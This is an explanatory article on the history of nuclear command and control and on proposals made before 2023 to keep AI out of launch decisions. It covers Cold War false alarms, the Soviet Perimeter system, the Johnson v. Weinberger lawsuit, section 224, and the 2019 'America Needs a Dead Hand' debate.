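# Proposals before 2023 to keep AI out of nuclear launch decisions

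## How is a nuclear launch decided, and where could a machine come in?

Nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) consists of the sensors, people, procedures and links through which a state detects an attack, decides on a response and sends launch orders. Computers have done some of this work since the 1950s. Before 2023, arms-control experts, think tanks and a US national commission asked governments to promise that only humans would decide to use nuclear weapons, no matter how much of the surrounding work machines did. The United States, the United Kingdom and France made that promise in 2022. A few writers had argued for more automation.

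Much of the disagreement is about what counts as part of the decision. A president who orders a launch acts on a warning that computers helped to assemble, usually picks from options that planners wrote long before, and sends the order to the crews over a network. A promise to keep humans in charge can cover all of these steps or only the president's choice.

### Who decides

In the United States, only the president has the authority to order a nuclear launch. This rule, known as sole authority, dates to 1948, when the National Security Council adopted a paper that left the decision to use atomic weapons to the "Chief Executive". The Defense Department reaffirmed the rule in 2024. The Federation of American Scientists' *All the King's Weapons* treats it as largely a policy tradition, while the Congressional Research Service, which advises Congress, derives it from the president's constitutional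 role as commander in chief.

The decision to launch US nuclear weapons rests with the president, who needs nobody's agreement and whom neither the generals nor Congress can overrule. Officers have to obey an order only if it is lawful, but the Congressional Research Service expects doubts about legality to lead to consultation and a changed order more often than to a refusal. General Mark Milley, then chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, told Congress in 2021 that the chairman is part of the "chain of communication" for a launch but not the chain of command.

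### From the sensor to the launch crew

The American network has perhaps 250 separate systems on the ground, in the air and in space, according to an estimate in the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) on NC3. In an attack, infrared satellites would detect the missile launches first. Long-range radars in Alaska, Greenland, the United Kingdom and elsewhere would then track the missiles.

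Warning centres next have to establish whether the signal is real. Chambers, Warden and colleagues (2019), in *Presidential Decision Time Regarding Nuclear Weapons Employment*, a study that Congress had required, describe three checks. Human analysts interpret the data and ask, among other things, whether the international situation makes an attack plausible. Two sources that work on different physical principles, such as infrared satellites and radar, must both register the event. Officers then hold a conference to compare what they have, and some conferences go no further, because the participants conclude that the warning was false. (American warning systems have raised false alarms more than once.)

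Software already merges the sensor data at this stage. In *Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear Operations*, a study for the State Department, McDonnell, Chesnut and colleagues (2023) trace the practice to the Semi-Automatic Ground Environment, an air-defence network of the late 1950s. It combined radar tracks of incoming bombers, then directed fighters and missiles towards them. Because one author visited a radar on Cape Cod in 2014, they are sure that today's missile-warning system merges its data automatically, but they could not tell whether it used anything more advanced. Newer AI might pick out signs of a coming attack that analysts do not yet look for, and might also work out the enemy's targets while the missiles are still in the air.

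If checks support the warning, the president joins an emergency conference with the secretary of defense, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs and other military leaders, who describe the attack and explain the options. A military aide who stays near the president carries the "football", a satchel that reportedly holds a book of prepared war plans. The president can choose one of these plans, wait, or, if time allows, ask US Strategic Command, the headquarters responsible for the nuclear forces, to prepare another. Chambers and colleagues write that the participants go back and forth between assessing the situation and working out responses, without presuming that a launch will follow. They object to the common picture of a conveyor belt from alarm to launch. They grant that there is less room for deliberation when time is short, and that the conference system also allows a very quick decision.

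Machines have done least in this part of the sequence. As of 2019, the president would have been briefed by voice or video conference, without visual aids like the hurricane models used in other emergencies. The Air Force was leading work on a decision-support tool to provide such an aid. McDonnell and colleagues list software that could process the conference discussion and bring up relevant courses of action, narrow the possible responses to a shortlist, or predict how the adversary would react to each. None of these is a known programme. The United States was exploring decision aids for conventional war, but McDonnell and colleagues found it unclear whether it would also use them for nuclear decisions.

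A president who decides to launch proves their identity to the Pentagon with codes from a card called the "biscuit". The codes don't verify that the order is sound. The order then goes out to the forces as an Emergency Action Message over satellites, ground links and aircraft, including planes that relay it to submarines at sea. Fixed-rule software already automates the transmission. Further automation could route messages around damaged parts of the network, watch the network for intruders, and check the president's identity biometrically.

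Finally, the crews of the missile control centres, submarines and bombers authenticate the message and carry it out. According to Bruce Blair, an expert on nuclear command cited in the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2021), the war room needs "a minute or so" to execute the order, the land-based Minuteman missiles fire in two minutes and the submarines in 15, and nobody can reverse the order afterwards. Computers then guide the missile to its target. They may also do some of the work before launch. McDonnell and colleagues think the United States is probably working on software to reassign spare missiles automatically when others fail. They also quote an account of a Russian system, Signal-A, that lets the general staff retarget missiles remotely. According to that account, the staff send the number of a stored plan, and the equipment selects the new flight path in 10 to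 15 seconds.

### Why there are only minutes

A missile from Russian territory would take around 30 minutes to reach the United States, and one from a submarine near the coast perhaps half that. If the president wants to retaliate before the warheads land, the whole sequence from detection to firing has to fit into the flight time. Detection and assessment take up the first minutes, and authentication, transmission and firing take up the last. The Congressional Research Service reports estimates that this leaves the president less than 10 minutes to absorb the information, review the options and choose. A missile from a nearby submarine would leave even less time, because the other steps would take just as long.

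Chambers and colleagues point out that even perfect detection of a large missile attack would gain only seconds or minutes, because the missiles' flight time sets the limit. Advocates of automation add that newer weapons shorten the time further, a claim known as attack-time compression.

The hurry makes sense only if a state plans to launch on warning, which means firing missiles after sensors report an attack and before the incoming warheads arrive. The main use of this plan is to keep intercontinental ballistic missiles from being destroyed in their silos, which are fixed and can be targeted in advance. Bombers can take off, given enough notice, and submarines on patrol are very hard to find. A state whose weapons can survive in this way has a second-strike capability, meaning it can still retaliate after a nuclear attack. Its leader can wait until there is no doubt that an attack has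 taken place. Submarines take longer to fire than silo missiles, on Blair's figures, but launching from them is also the least urgent.

The United States keeps the option of launching on warning, though several administrations have said that they do not rely on it. Critics want to give up the option. They argue that if a president had launched within the half-hour available after one of the Cold War's false warnings, it would have started a global nuclear war, and that a president who cannot launch early will have to wait for better information. Defenders reply that the president can already choose to wait, and would be unlikely to mistake an ambiguous signal for an all-out attack. Chambers and colleagues side with the defenders because they think Russia would be more tempted to strike first if it could count on destroying US missiles in their silos. They also think the pressure to launch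 early would be high only in a massive attack that looked likely to succeed, a scenario they call extremely unlikely.

The deadline of a few minutes therefore applies to a president who wants to launch the silo missiles before they are destroyed, or who fears that the attack will kill the leadership or cut its links to the forces. More submarines would not fix a broken chain of command. The Soviet Union built a system called Perimeter for that situation.

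### Fixed rules and machine learning

"Automation" covers two different technologies. In fixed-rule automation, which McDonnell and colleagues call classic AI, programmers write the rules the computer follows, such as raising an alert if an infrared satellite and a radar both register a launch. Engineers can read and test these rules, but the rules tend to fail in situations the programmers did not anticipate. In machine learning, programmers supply examples and a training procedure, and the system derives its own way of sorting new cases. It can find patterns that nobody specified, but its designers often cannot explain why it gave a particular answer, and its reliability depends on how well the examples match the situation in which people use it. There are no real examples of a nuclear missile attack on the United States, so developers would have to use simulations, exercises and test launches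 instead.

How a system works doesn't determine how much power it has. A simple rule could launch a missile if someone wired it to do so, while a sophisticated neural network might only label satellite photographs.

### Four roles for a machine

For that reason it helps to sort the possible uses by what the machine contributes to the launch:

- Informing: the system collects, merges or assesses information, as warning software does with sensor data.
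- Recommending: it proposes or ranks responses for a person to choose from.
- Authorising: it gives the order to use nuclear weapons, or releases that order when certain conditions hold.
- Executing: it carries out an order that someone has already given, by sending the message, assigning the missiles or guiding them.

Computers have been involved for decades in informing launch decisions and in the systems for executing them. McDonnell and colleagues give one example of a machine that could also authorise a launch, in a notional forecast for 2035 that they wrote to start discussion and not as a prediction. In it, Russia gives a machine authority to release nuclear weapons under set conditions, so that killing the country's leaders would not prevent retaliation.

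The boundary between informing and recommending is the least firm of these boundaries. Software that shows the president three of thirty possible responses supplies information but also hides the other 27. The US military is most interested in this area. General Anthony Cotton, as head of Strategic Command, said that it would use AI "to enable and accelerate human decision-making" and keep a human in the loop. GovCIO Media's *Stratcom Commander* quotes a later commander, Correll, as saying that the first nation to harness AI fully and responsibly would gain a "possibly existential advantage" in fields including sensing, analysis, planning, and command and control. Correll also wanted to preserve human judgment.

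A pledge that only humans will authorise nuclear use leaves the other three roles open to machines. Extending the pledge to informing the decision would cover much more, but it is unclear how it would then apply to warning software that has been in service for years.

### In, on and out of the loop

Governments have mostly phrased their commitments in terms of a "loop". The usual reference point is the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2012), a directive that sorts weapons by the human operator's role but never uses the term "loop". A semi-autonomous weapon engages only targets that an operator has selected. An autonomous weapon, once activated, "can select and engage targets without further intervention by a human operator". Human-supervised weapons are autonomous weapons that an operator can stop before the damage becomes unacceptable. The Congressional Research Service's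 *Defense Primer* (2026) on autonomous weapons matches these categories to the popular terms, with a human in the loop for semi-autonomous weapons, on the loop for human-supervised ones, and out of the loop for fully autonomous ones. The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) has since replaced the 2012 directive.

These definitions concern a weapon and its target, so they must be adapted to fit a launch decision. The directive counts a "fire and forget" missile as semi-autonomous because a person chose its target. By the same reasoning, a nuclear missile that flies itself to a target chosen by a human has a human in the loop, whatever produced the warning that led to its launch. The terms mean something different when applied to the whole chain of command. With a human in the loop, no launch order goes out until a person approves it. With a human on the loop, the order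 goes out unless a person stops it in time. With the human out of the loop, the system needs no approval and nobody supervises it.

The 2012 directive allowed human-supervised weapons to defend bases, ships and other crewed platforms against attacks too fast or too numerous for operators to handle one by one, as long as the weapons did not select people as targets. Such supervision would be much less useful in a nuclear launch, where the supervisor might have a couple of minutes to object and could not call the missiles back. Requiring human approval has a different weakness, automation bias, which is the tendency to accept what a machine reports without checking it enough. The Arms Control Association's *"Human in the Loop" and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance* (2026) finds a "broad but loose consensus" among nuclear-armed states for keeping a human in the loop, but no agreed definitions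 or limits on how they may use AI in nuclear operations.

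## How far was nuclear war automated before 2017, and who objected?

The demand that a human make the launch decision predates modern AI. It arose over ordinary computers, which by the late 1970s could report a Soviet attack within minutes but sometimes gave false alarms. The United States automated only warning, transmission and guidance, and a person had to give the order to launch. That person was not always the president, because Cold War presidents gave some top commanders advance authority to use nuclear weapons in an emergency. The Soviet Union automated more with Perimeter, though accounts differ on how much more. The American objectors included senior officials, scientists, a computer professional who sued the secretary of defense and, on missile defence, Congress.

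### The false alarms

On November 9, 1979, the computers of NORAD, the US-Canadian command responsible for missile warning, falsely showed a mass Soviet attack. According to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing*, operators saw the pattern of an all-out strike on command centres, bombers and land-based missiles. The warning appeared at four command posts, so it did not look like a local glitch. Missile crews went on heightened alert, bomber crews went to their planes, and at least 10 fighters took off.

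The attack was simulated data from a training scenario, which someone had fed into the live warning computer by mistake. Officers checked the satellites and radars, none of which had detected a missile. Schaefer (1981), in *'Launch On Warning'*, an article against computer-driven launch, writes that the error was discovered in under six minutes.

Two accounts of how seriously Washington took the alarm are hard to reconcile. In NTI's *Error Alerts U.S. Forces To a False Missile Attack* (1979), a news summary from that month, defence officials say they were sceptical and did not think the alert urgent enough to notify top officials. But according to the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call*, Zbigniew Brzezinski, the national security adviser, was about to ring President Carter when the warning turned out to be false. Kimball (2019) places Brzezinski's night-time call in June 1980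 instead, when an aide told him that the computers showed 2,200 Soviet missiles.

*Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* (Hart and Goldwater, 1980), an investigation by two senators, gives the best account of the June alarms. At about 2:26 a.m. on June 3, a display at Strategic Air Command, which ran the bombers and land-based missiles, showed two submarine-launched missiles heading for the United States. Eighteen seconds later it showed more. Staff there called NORAD, where nobody had any sign of a launch, but the duty controller still sent the bomber crews to start their engines. The screen cleared, then showed a different attack by land-based missiles, and the Pentagon's command post also began to receive warnings.

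Within minutes everyone had concluded that the data were wrong, because the sensors had detected nothing, the numbers on the screens did not follow the sequence of a real attack, and different command posts were being shown different attacks.

The cause was a faulty chip. NORAD constantly sent the other command posts a message to check that its lines were open. The message had the same format as a real attack warning, with zeros where the numbers of missiles would go. The chip, in the equipment that assembled this message, randomly replaced some of the zeros with twos. On June 6, NORAD ran the system in the same configuration to find the fault and reproduced the false warning, and the bomber crews started their engines again.

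A training scenario is harder to dismiss than random twos because it is written to look like a real attack. In 1979 the data looked plausible, and the operators could identify the error because the sensors had detected nothing.

Hart and Goldwater concluded that the United States had not come close to nuclear war in June 1980, because people had recognized the electronics' errors. Harold Brown, the defense secretary, gave Carter a similar assurance in a secret memo that Time later reported. Brown expected the automated parts of the system to give misleading information from time to time, but saw no chance that anyone would take an irreversible step based on ambiguous computer data.

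The senators' one worry about the staff was whether they could have handled a real attack that began with stray data, since there was "an air of confusion" after they decided that the data were false. Some of the human responses were also fairly mechanical. The Pacific Command's airborne command post took off after NORAD's commander had confirmed that there was no threat, because preparing it for take-off was part of the procedure. The duty officer at Strategic Air Command was instructed to alert the bombers on any indication of attack. After June, under most conditions, the officer first had to compare NORAD's data with the sensors' data.

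The Soviet response to a false alarm in 1983 depended heavily on one officer. On the night of September 26, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was on duty at the centre near Moscow that received data from the Soviet warning satellites. The system reported one American missile, then four more. Petrov told his superiors that it was a false alarm. He later explained that nobody would start a nuclear war with five missiles, and that he did not trust the new satellite system. Ground radars never confirmed the launches. Investigators attributed the false alarm to sunlight reflected off high clouds.

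The World's *Declassified document casts a new light on Soviet war scare in 1983* (2015) gives the duty officer, Petrov, sole credit for stopping a retaliatory launch. That probably overstates his role, since he could not launch anything, and the officers and leaders above him would have had to believe the warning and act on it. But they would have had only minutes to decide, and US-Soviet relations were bad that year. A US intelligence review released in 2015 concluded that the United States might inadvertently have put relations with the Soviet Union "on a hair trigger" in 1983.

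### Perimeter

Soviet engineers built Perimeter, which entered service in 1985, to get an order to retaliate out even if a strike on Moscow had killed the leadership. Much of what is public about it comes from Valery Yarynich, a Soviet colonel who worked on it, from Bruce Blair, who described it in the American press in 1993, and from David Hoffman's history *The Dead Hand* (2009). In their version it works like this:

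1. In a crisis, the top leadership or the General Staff switches the system on. Otherwise it does nothing.
2. Sensors look for signs of nuclear explosions on Soviet soil, such as seismic shocks, radiation and changes in air pressure.
3. If the sensors find them, the system checks whether it still has contact with the General Staff. As long as it does, the decision stays with the leadership.
4. If the links are dead, the authority to launch passes to a few duty officers in a deep bunker.
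5. The officers fire command rockets, which carry radio transmitters instead of warheads. As the rockets fly over the country, they broadcast the launch order to whatever missiles have survived.

On this account, there is a human in the loop. The officers in the bunker would know little more than that the leadership had switched the system on, that there had been nuclear explosions, and that nobody in Moscow was answering, but they could still refuse to launch. Hoffman reports that the Soviet Union also considered but rejected a fully automatic version with no officers.

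Soviet insiders gave conflicting accounts of the system. Varfolomei Korobushin, a former deputy chief of staff of the Soviet missile forces, told American interviewers in 1992 that once someone activated it in a crisis, it would launch the missiles automatically, even if every command centre had been destroyed. Viktor Surikov, a missile designer, told them in 1993 that engineers had designed such a system but the military leadership had rejected it. Surikov's account fits Hoffman's, and Korobushin may have been describing the design that was never built, but the public evidence doesn't settle the question.

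The present state of Perimeter is just as uncertain. Sergei Karakaev, the commander of Russia's missile forces, said in 2011 that it existed and was on duty, and described it as a way of reaching launchers when other links had failed. That would make it a backup transmitter for orders someone has already given. Viktor Yesin, a former chief of staff of the same forces, said in 2018 that it still worked and that Russia had improved it. Neither statement establishes whether an officer must still decide to launch the rockets after the sensors detect an attack.

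Yarynich defended the system as a safeguard. A leader who received a doubtful warning did not have to launch at once for fear of losing the chance. The leader could switch on Perimeter and wait, since retaliation would follow even if the warning proved true and Moscow was destroyed. This is a serious argument, and it is an argument against launch on warning as much as for automation. It depends on the sensors not mistaking something else for a nuclear attack while the links happen to be down. And because the Soviet Union kept Perimeter secret, it could not deter an American attack in the way that an announced system might. (Two American writers proposed a US counterpart in 2019.)

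### Objections to launch on warning

American critics, many of whom worked for the government, mostly objected to launch on warning because it left so little time between a computer's report and an irreversible order. National Security Archive (2019), a collection of declassified records, goes back to a study by the National Security Council's planning board during the "missile gap" scare around 1960. The board pointed out that missiles, unlike bombers, could not be recalled, and thought it essential to avoid firing them on a false warning. Robert McNamara, defense secretary under Kennedy, reportedly told an Air Force general that the United States would never launch on warning while he held the job, even if it needed 10,000 Minuteman missiles to be sure enough would survive.

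A recurring complaint was that the warnings were unreliable. Early in the Nixon administration, a White House analyst reported that half of the initial reports from one type of radar were false, although the new satellites might produce only one false alarm a year. In 1970 Gerard Smith, the chief American arms negotiator, asked the Soviet delegation whether governments should fire missiles "solely on the possibly fallible reading of signals" from warning systems. Smith thought doing so would raise the risk of a war nobody wanted.

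By the autumn of 1979, the US war plan included an option to launch under attack, a term that officials often used interchangeably with launch on warning. William Odom, an officer on the White House staff, made the most complete case against the option that autumn. He argued that the warning systems were not good enough to establish that the missile fields were under attack, that the American missiles would hit empty Soviet silos, and that their explosions could destroy American warheads arriving in a later strike. He wanted to cancel the option, but the administration kept it.

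Supporters of launch on warning cared mainly about deterrence. Harold Brown argued in the early 1970s, before becoming defense secretary, that the Soviet Union would find an attack on U.S. missile silos risky and unattractive if the missiles might be gone by the time the warheads arrived. President Reagan later chose not to rely on launch on warning irrevocably, but to leave Soviet planners unsure of what the United States would do. This policy preserved the deterrent without committing the government to launch, but it also required keeping the forces and procedures needed for a quick launch.

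Schaefer collected objections from people outside government that were similar to those of the 2020s. Herbert York, a former director of the Livermore weapons laboratory, had complained in 1969 that a "preprogrammed President" would be making the decision. Herbert Scoville, formerly of the CIA, did not think the fate of the world should depend on computers. William Perry, an enthusiast for military electronics who had just left the Pentagon's top research post, said that launch on warning amounted to handing over the decision to start a third world war. Richard Garwin, a physicist and government adviser, by contrast, accepted that some risk of error would remain but thought the deterrent was worth that risk.

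The American option to launch on warning was never as automatic as Schaefer implied. She wrote as if it would leave the decision entirely to machines, with at most a yes or no from the president. York's complaint doesn't depend on full automation, however. If a president has only a few minutes, a computer's warning and a list of prepared plans, it is fair to ask how much of the decision is still the president's. Computer scientists also took up the issue. Borning (1987) asked whether a computer failure could start a nuclear war and whether adopting launch on warning would be responsible.

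### Johnson against the secretary of defense

Clifford Johnson, a computer professional from London, took this objection to court. He decided to act when the United States deployed cruise missiles in his home town. On February 29, 1984, he sued Defense Secretary Caspar Weinberger without a lawyer, but with the advice and endorsement of Computer Professionals for Social Responsibility. The following year, he posted the main part of his complaint in an online digest, *Forum on Risks to the Public in Computer Systems* (Neumann, 1985).

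The complaint targeted any set of procedures by which the United States might fire nuclear missiles, in peacetime, on an electronic warning and before anyone had conclusively confirmed that hostilities had begun. Johnson argued that:

- the response time was so short that neither the president nor the president's agents could exercise competent judgment;
- the capability was therefore "essentially autonomous", and a computer error could well start an accidental war;
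- this surrendered both Congress's power to declare war and the president's ability to command the armed forces, so it was unconstitutional twice over.

A second count relied on the United Nations Charter, which obliges members to settle disputes peacefully. Johnson wanted the court to declare the capability unconstitutional in peacetime.

The district court dismissed the case on July 18, 1984, without hearing evidence. It held that the dispute fell under the political question doctrine, by which courts leave certain matters to the president and Congress. Johnson appealed, now with a lawyer, Claudia Brisson. The U.S. Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit heard the appeal on July 10, 1985, and the transcript, *Johnson vs. Weinberger* (1985), shows that the judges took the idea seriously.

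John Penrose, for the government, said the issue was whether courts should be deciding on launch on warning, not whether it was "the dumbest idea since the Dred Scott decision", the Supreme Court's 1857 ruling on slavery. He argued that the Constitution gives military and diplomatic affairs to Congress and the president, that Congress had approved any such capability by paying for it, and that judges had no workable standard to apply. One judge challenged this, suggesting that if the decision to strike "would be turned over to a computer", setting up the system was in effect a declaration of war, and funding it was not the same as approving it.

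Brisson conceded that approval by Congress would resolve the objection about declaring war. The objection that the president had delegated command to a computer, which she called the basis of the argument, would remain. This second objection is the part of the suit closest to the later pledges.

Penrose's best reply was that if a surprise attack from a submarine off the coast could hit Washington in three minutes, Johnson's theory would stop the president and Congress from working together on any way to respond. A judge added that the technology to respond might itself be a powerful deterrent. The suit also had a factual weakness. When asked whether the capability already existed, Brisson said it did, then agreed the government had not implemented it, then said the complaint might need amending. Because the case ended at the first stage, no court tested Johnson's central claim that the response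 was too fast for human judgment.

Johnson never got his declaration. Justia's *1988 Ninth Circuit US Court of Appeals Case Law* lists a decision in *Johnson v. Weinberger* on June 27, 1988. Judge Beezer, who had not sat at the 1985 hearing, wrote the opinion, so the 1988 decision may belong to a second suit over the same policy.

### Section 224 and missile defence

Brisson had told the judges that the suit did not cover weapons that intercept missiles. Congress dealt with such weapons two years later. The Strategic Defense Initiative, or "Star Wars", was President Reagan's plan to shoot down Soviet missiles in flight, preferably just after launch, when they are slow, bright and still carrying all their warheads. This phase lasts at most five minutes.

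In January 1988, the Christian Science Monitor's *People in the 'star wars' cockpit* examined the Pentagon's timetable. The interceptors had to launch about 58 seconds after the Soviet missiles did, and the sensors would need about 30 seconds to register the attack. That left the commander 28 seconds to decide, far less than a president would have for a nuclear launch. Critics concluded that computers would end up firing the system. An earlier private proposal would have avoided the problem by firing the interceptors before the Soviet missiles launched.

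Computer scientists had already been arguing about whether anyone could write the software. David Parnas resigned from the programme's computing panel because he thought nobody could make the software trustworthy. Jim Horning, who spent a day with the panel in August 1985, reported in Neumann's digest that the remaining members accepted Parnas's assessment of existing techniques and did not expect AI to solve the problem. But Major Simon Worden of the programme's office expected AI to write and debug the software. Martin Moore, who had written software for destroying errant rockets at Cape Canaveral, thought some system would sooner or later get life-and-death authority over the whole planet. He wanted good engineers to help make it reliable instead of refusing to work on it.

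In *Memorandum From the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff (Crowe)*, Admiral William Crowe told the programme's director in 1987 that there was "a firm military requirement" for man-in-the-loop control. He warned that switching the defences on by accident could have severe consequences. The designers would have to allow time for a person to decide.

Congress put a similar requirement into law that December, in section 224 of the *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Years 1988 and 1989* (1987). The section forbids federal agencies to plan, fund or support command systems that would let missile defences fire on missiles in the boost or post-boost phase "except by affirmative human decision at an appropriate level of authority". Congressional aides called it the "PTL" amendment, for "people that launch". The programme's director, General James Abrahamson, wrote to Senator Dale Bumpers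 of Arkansas that the amendment did not conflict with the Pentagon's plans, which suggests that Bumpers was behind it or at least took an interest in it.

Abrahamson could agree so easily partly because he judged that the defences would lose hardly any performance if the decision came between 40 and 100 seconds after the Soviet launch. Detection would take 30 seconds, leaving the commander 10 to 70 seconds to decide. The law was also broadly worded. An "appropriate level of authority" could be the president or, in a tense period, the system's military commander. A single human decision to open fire would satisfy the law, and computers could then choose the targets. According to a forecast in one study for the programme, computers would eventually take over the allocation of weapons altogether.

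In 2011 Congress repealed section 222 of the same act but left section 224 in place, and an official compilation of February 2025 still included it. Section 224 applies only to defences against ballistic missiles in the first phases of their flight, and does not restrict who or what may launch a nuclear weapon.

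## What was the case for an automated American response?

Very few writers have argued in public for letting a machine order a nuclear launch. Two who came close were Adam Lowther, who taught courses on nuclear command for the US Air Force, and Curtis McGiffin, an associate dean at the Air Force Institute of Technology. In *America Needs a "Dead Hand"*, Lowther and McGiffin (2019) claimed that new Russian and Chinese weapons were shortening the time a president has to decide, and that the United States might need an AI system to respond in time. The article drew mostly hostile replies after it appeared in the online magazine War on the Rocks on August 16. The Air Force's Air University also posted it on its website.

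### Attack-time compression

The argument starts from the few minutes a president would have to respond before a missile landed. Lowther and McGiffin point out that this time has been shrinking since the 1950s, when Soviet bombers would have taken hours to reach the United States. They thought new weapons would leave a president six minutes at most.

These weapons included hypersonic cruise missiles, which Russia and China were still developing in 2019. They fly under power all the way to the target at around five times the speed of sound, and a RAND Corporation engineer quoted in the article thought one might arrive six minutes after launch. Stealthy cruise missiles are hard to see because they fly low, follow the terrain and take roundabout routes. A Russian firm was selling a launcher for them that looks like an ordinary shipping container. Lowther and McGiffin feared that Russia would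 use such missiles first, to destroy parts of the command network before the main attack.

A quicker decision helps against a fast missile but not against one that no sensor has detected, so the proposal would work against stealthy weapons only if AI also improved detection. Lowther and McGiffin hoped it would, and cited a Pentagon research programme on software that pieces scattered events together into a recognisable pattern.

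### Four ways out

Lowther and McGiffin considered three other remedies before they came to AI, and found each of them costly.

"America Needs a 'Dead Hand'" (2019) considered an alternative in which the United States would build forces sturdy enough to absorb a surprise attack and decide on a response afterwards. This would require redesigning a modernisation plan already expected to cost $494 billion over ten years, for example by putting the new land-based missiles on roads and railways instead of in the old silos. It would also mean accepting many American deaths, and perhaps the loss of the country's leaders, before any response. The article granted that such a force could deter an attack.

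Pre-emption would avoid the wait. The United States would invest in intelligence about an enemy's preparations and strike first when an attack looked imminent. They called this "antithetical to American values" but said it might be better than the destruction of American society.

They called the remaining alternative "equivalent danger". The United States would put nuclear cruise missiles on ships and submarines close to its adversaries, so that adversary leaders had as little time to respond to an attack as the president. They believed that fear had led to negotiations before the 1987 treaty banning intermediate-range missiles, and that it might now lead every power to negotiate. If one power refused, a race for the ability to strike first would follow.

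With the AI option, the president would decide in advance how to respond to each kind of attack. If an attack came, the system would detect it, select the approved response that fit, and direct the forces to carry it out. In the terms used earlier, the machine would authorise the launch, because it would release an order that the president had given conditionally.

The case for an automated response is stronger than most critics allowed. A president with six minutes, contradictory reports and failing communications may choose badly or not at all, but could have spent weeks thinking through the options beforehand. Presidents already choose from prepared plans, and Cold War presidents gave some commanders authority in advance. An enemy would also gain less from killing the president if the response did not depend on a president's order at the time. But even if the president had chosen the response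 in advance, the machine would still have to judge whether a particular signal was an attack, as people had to during the false alarms of 1979, 1980 and 1983.

The article is inconsistent about how much the machine would do. In one passage, the system "itself would determine the response". In another, AI is best suited to helping humans detect an attack and match it to a planned option, and would ease the time pressure only "to a small degree". Few of the critics objected to the second version, in which AI supports human decisions.

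The title is misleading too. By most accounts, Perimeter waited for nuclear explosions on Soviet soil and then left the decision to officers in a bunker. Lowther and McGiffin wrote that their system would go well beyond a "dead man" switch because it would assess the incoming threat itself. Field (2019) pointed out in *Strangelove redux* that their system would not necessarily wait for a nuclear explosion before launching. The proposal would therefore have given a machine considerably more authority than the system it was named after did.

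Lowther and McGiffin also wrote that whether the United States adopted the AI system, another of their options or something else was "not our primary concern". They mainly wanted to show that neither the existing modernisation plan nor its opponents had dealt with the loss of time. Field nevertheless concluded that they clearly favoured AI. That was a reasonable reading, given the paper's title and that AI is the only option it presents as a way to overcome the problem without a drastic change in strategy.

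### Were the new weapons really a new problem?

Luke O'Brien, an analyst of weapons of mass destruction, replied in the same magazine on September 11. O'Brien (2019), in *Whither Skynet?*, went through the Russian weapons one at a time and denied that they had changed much:

- Avangard, a hypersonic vehicle that glides to its target after a ballistic missile has launched it, is slower than an ordinary intercontinental missile over a long route. The president would therefore have more time, though it would be harder to tell where the weapon was going to land.
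- Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo, can hit ports and coastal cities but could hardly reach an air base in Nebraska, and would be unlikely to get close enough to Washington to threaten the leadership there.
- Cruise missiles fired from submarines off the coast do endanger Washington, but they have done so for decades. During the Cold War the Soviet Union could have used dozens of submarines for this, and the United States planned for it by dispersing its leaders among fixed and mobile sites.

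O'Brien thought that Russia had built these weapons mainly to get past American missile defences, as President Putin had said openly.

The point about Avangard is O'Brien's own and isn't supported by flight times. It is plausible, because infrared satellites should detect the launch of the ballistic missile carrying the glider as early as any other launch, so the glider would shorten the warning only if it were faster over the whole route. But O'Brien did not discuss hypersonic cruise missiles, the weapons behind the six-minute figure. The reply weakens the claim that Russia's new weapons in general leave less time, but it doesn't rule out that some of them will.

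A more basic objection is that the United States doesn't need to respond quickly. O'Brien noted that some ballistic missile submarines are always at sea. Michael Horowitz, a political scientist at the University of Pennsylvania, had told Field in August that a country with a secure second-strike capability can probably cope with some changes in the speed of an attack. He thought this was the main reason the United States would not build the system.

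Lowther and McGiffin answered, correctly, that a second strike means there has already been a first one. But an automated launch would not save the victims of the first strike, since the enemy's missiles would already be on their way. It could save them only by deterring the attack, and Lowther and McGiffin had conceded that a sturdy second-strike force might do that too. The automated system would also let the silo missiles launch before the enemy's warheads landed, and it could respond even if the president were dead.

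The second argument is better, because submarines need an order. O'Brien proposed cheaper ways to get one to them, including more mobile command posts, spare communications, and restoring mid-air refuelling to the next presidential aircraft so that a president could stay aloft longer. Another suggestion was a "letter of last resort", sealed instructions like those British prime ministers write for their submarine commanders in case the government is destroyed. As with the AI proposal, the leader would decide in advance, but a person would judge whether the attack had happened and would have much longer than six minutes to do it.

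O'Brien also doubted that the machine would have reliable information. Before a war, an enemy has good reason to feed false data to American sensors. Once fighting starts, it may destroy the satellites, aircraft and communication links that supply the data, perhaps as part of a conventional campaign with no nuclear purpose. Lowther and McGiffin had mentioned a program that plays the board game Go better than any human, but in Go both players can see every piece. O'Brien argued that a system that reacts to ambiguous or missing data might start a war by mistake, while one tolerant enough to avoid this may be no better at meeting the deadline than the people it replaces.

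O'Brien still wanted the United States to have military AI as an aid to the people making decisions. In 1962, American intelligence photographed a Soviet cargo ship, the *Aleksandrovsk*, loading at a base known to store nuclear warheads, and later photographed it unloading in Cuba. Analysts did not connect the pictures until January 1963, after the missile crisis. During the crisis, American commanders planned to bomb and invade Cuba without knowing what the pictures showed. Software that made such connections quickly could keep leaders from blundering into a war.

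### Shanahan's refusal and Lowther's answer

Lieutenant General Jack Shanahan, the Pentagon's most prominent advocate of AI, also rejected the proposal. He directed the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, which was set up to spread AI through the armed forces. At a Georgetown University conference in September 2019, he said that nobody was keener than he was to integrate AI into the Defense Department, but that he made an exception for nuclear command and control. Breaking Defense's *No AI For Nuclear Command & Control* (2019) reports that he had read the "dead hand" article and that his immediate answer was "No. We do not."

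Shanahan gave two reasons: a nuclear launch was "the ultimate human decision", and the technology was still immature. Better technology could remove only the second reason. His answer was not a statement of nuclear policy, since his centre had no part in modernising the command system. He also did not want a treaty. He disliked the term "arms control" for a largely commercial technology, and preferred to start with international rules and norms.

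Lowther (2019) replied to the critics on October 4, this time writing alone, in *The Big and Urgent Task of Revitalizing Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications*. He said that the original article's title was deliberately provocative, to draw attention to a neglected subject, and that the critics had turned the article into a straw man. He defended its account of the problem more firmly than its proposed solution. He argued that even a modernised network might fail under a combination of cyberattacks, electromagnetic pulses, glide vehicles and cruise missiles before the president could work through the options. The usual order of detect, decide and direct might then have to become decide, detect and direct, with a role for AI.

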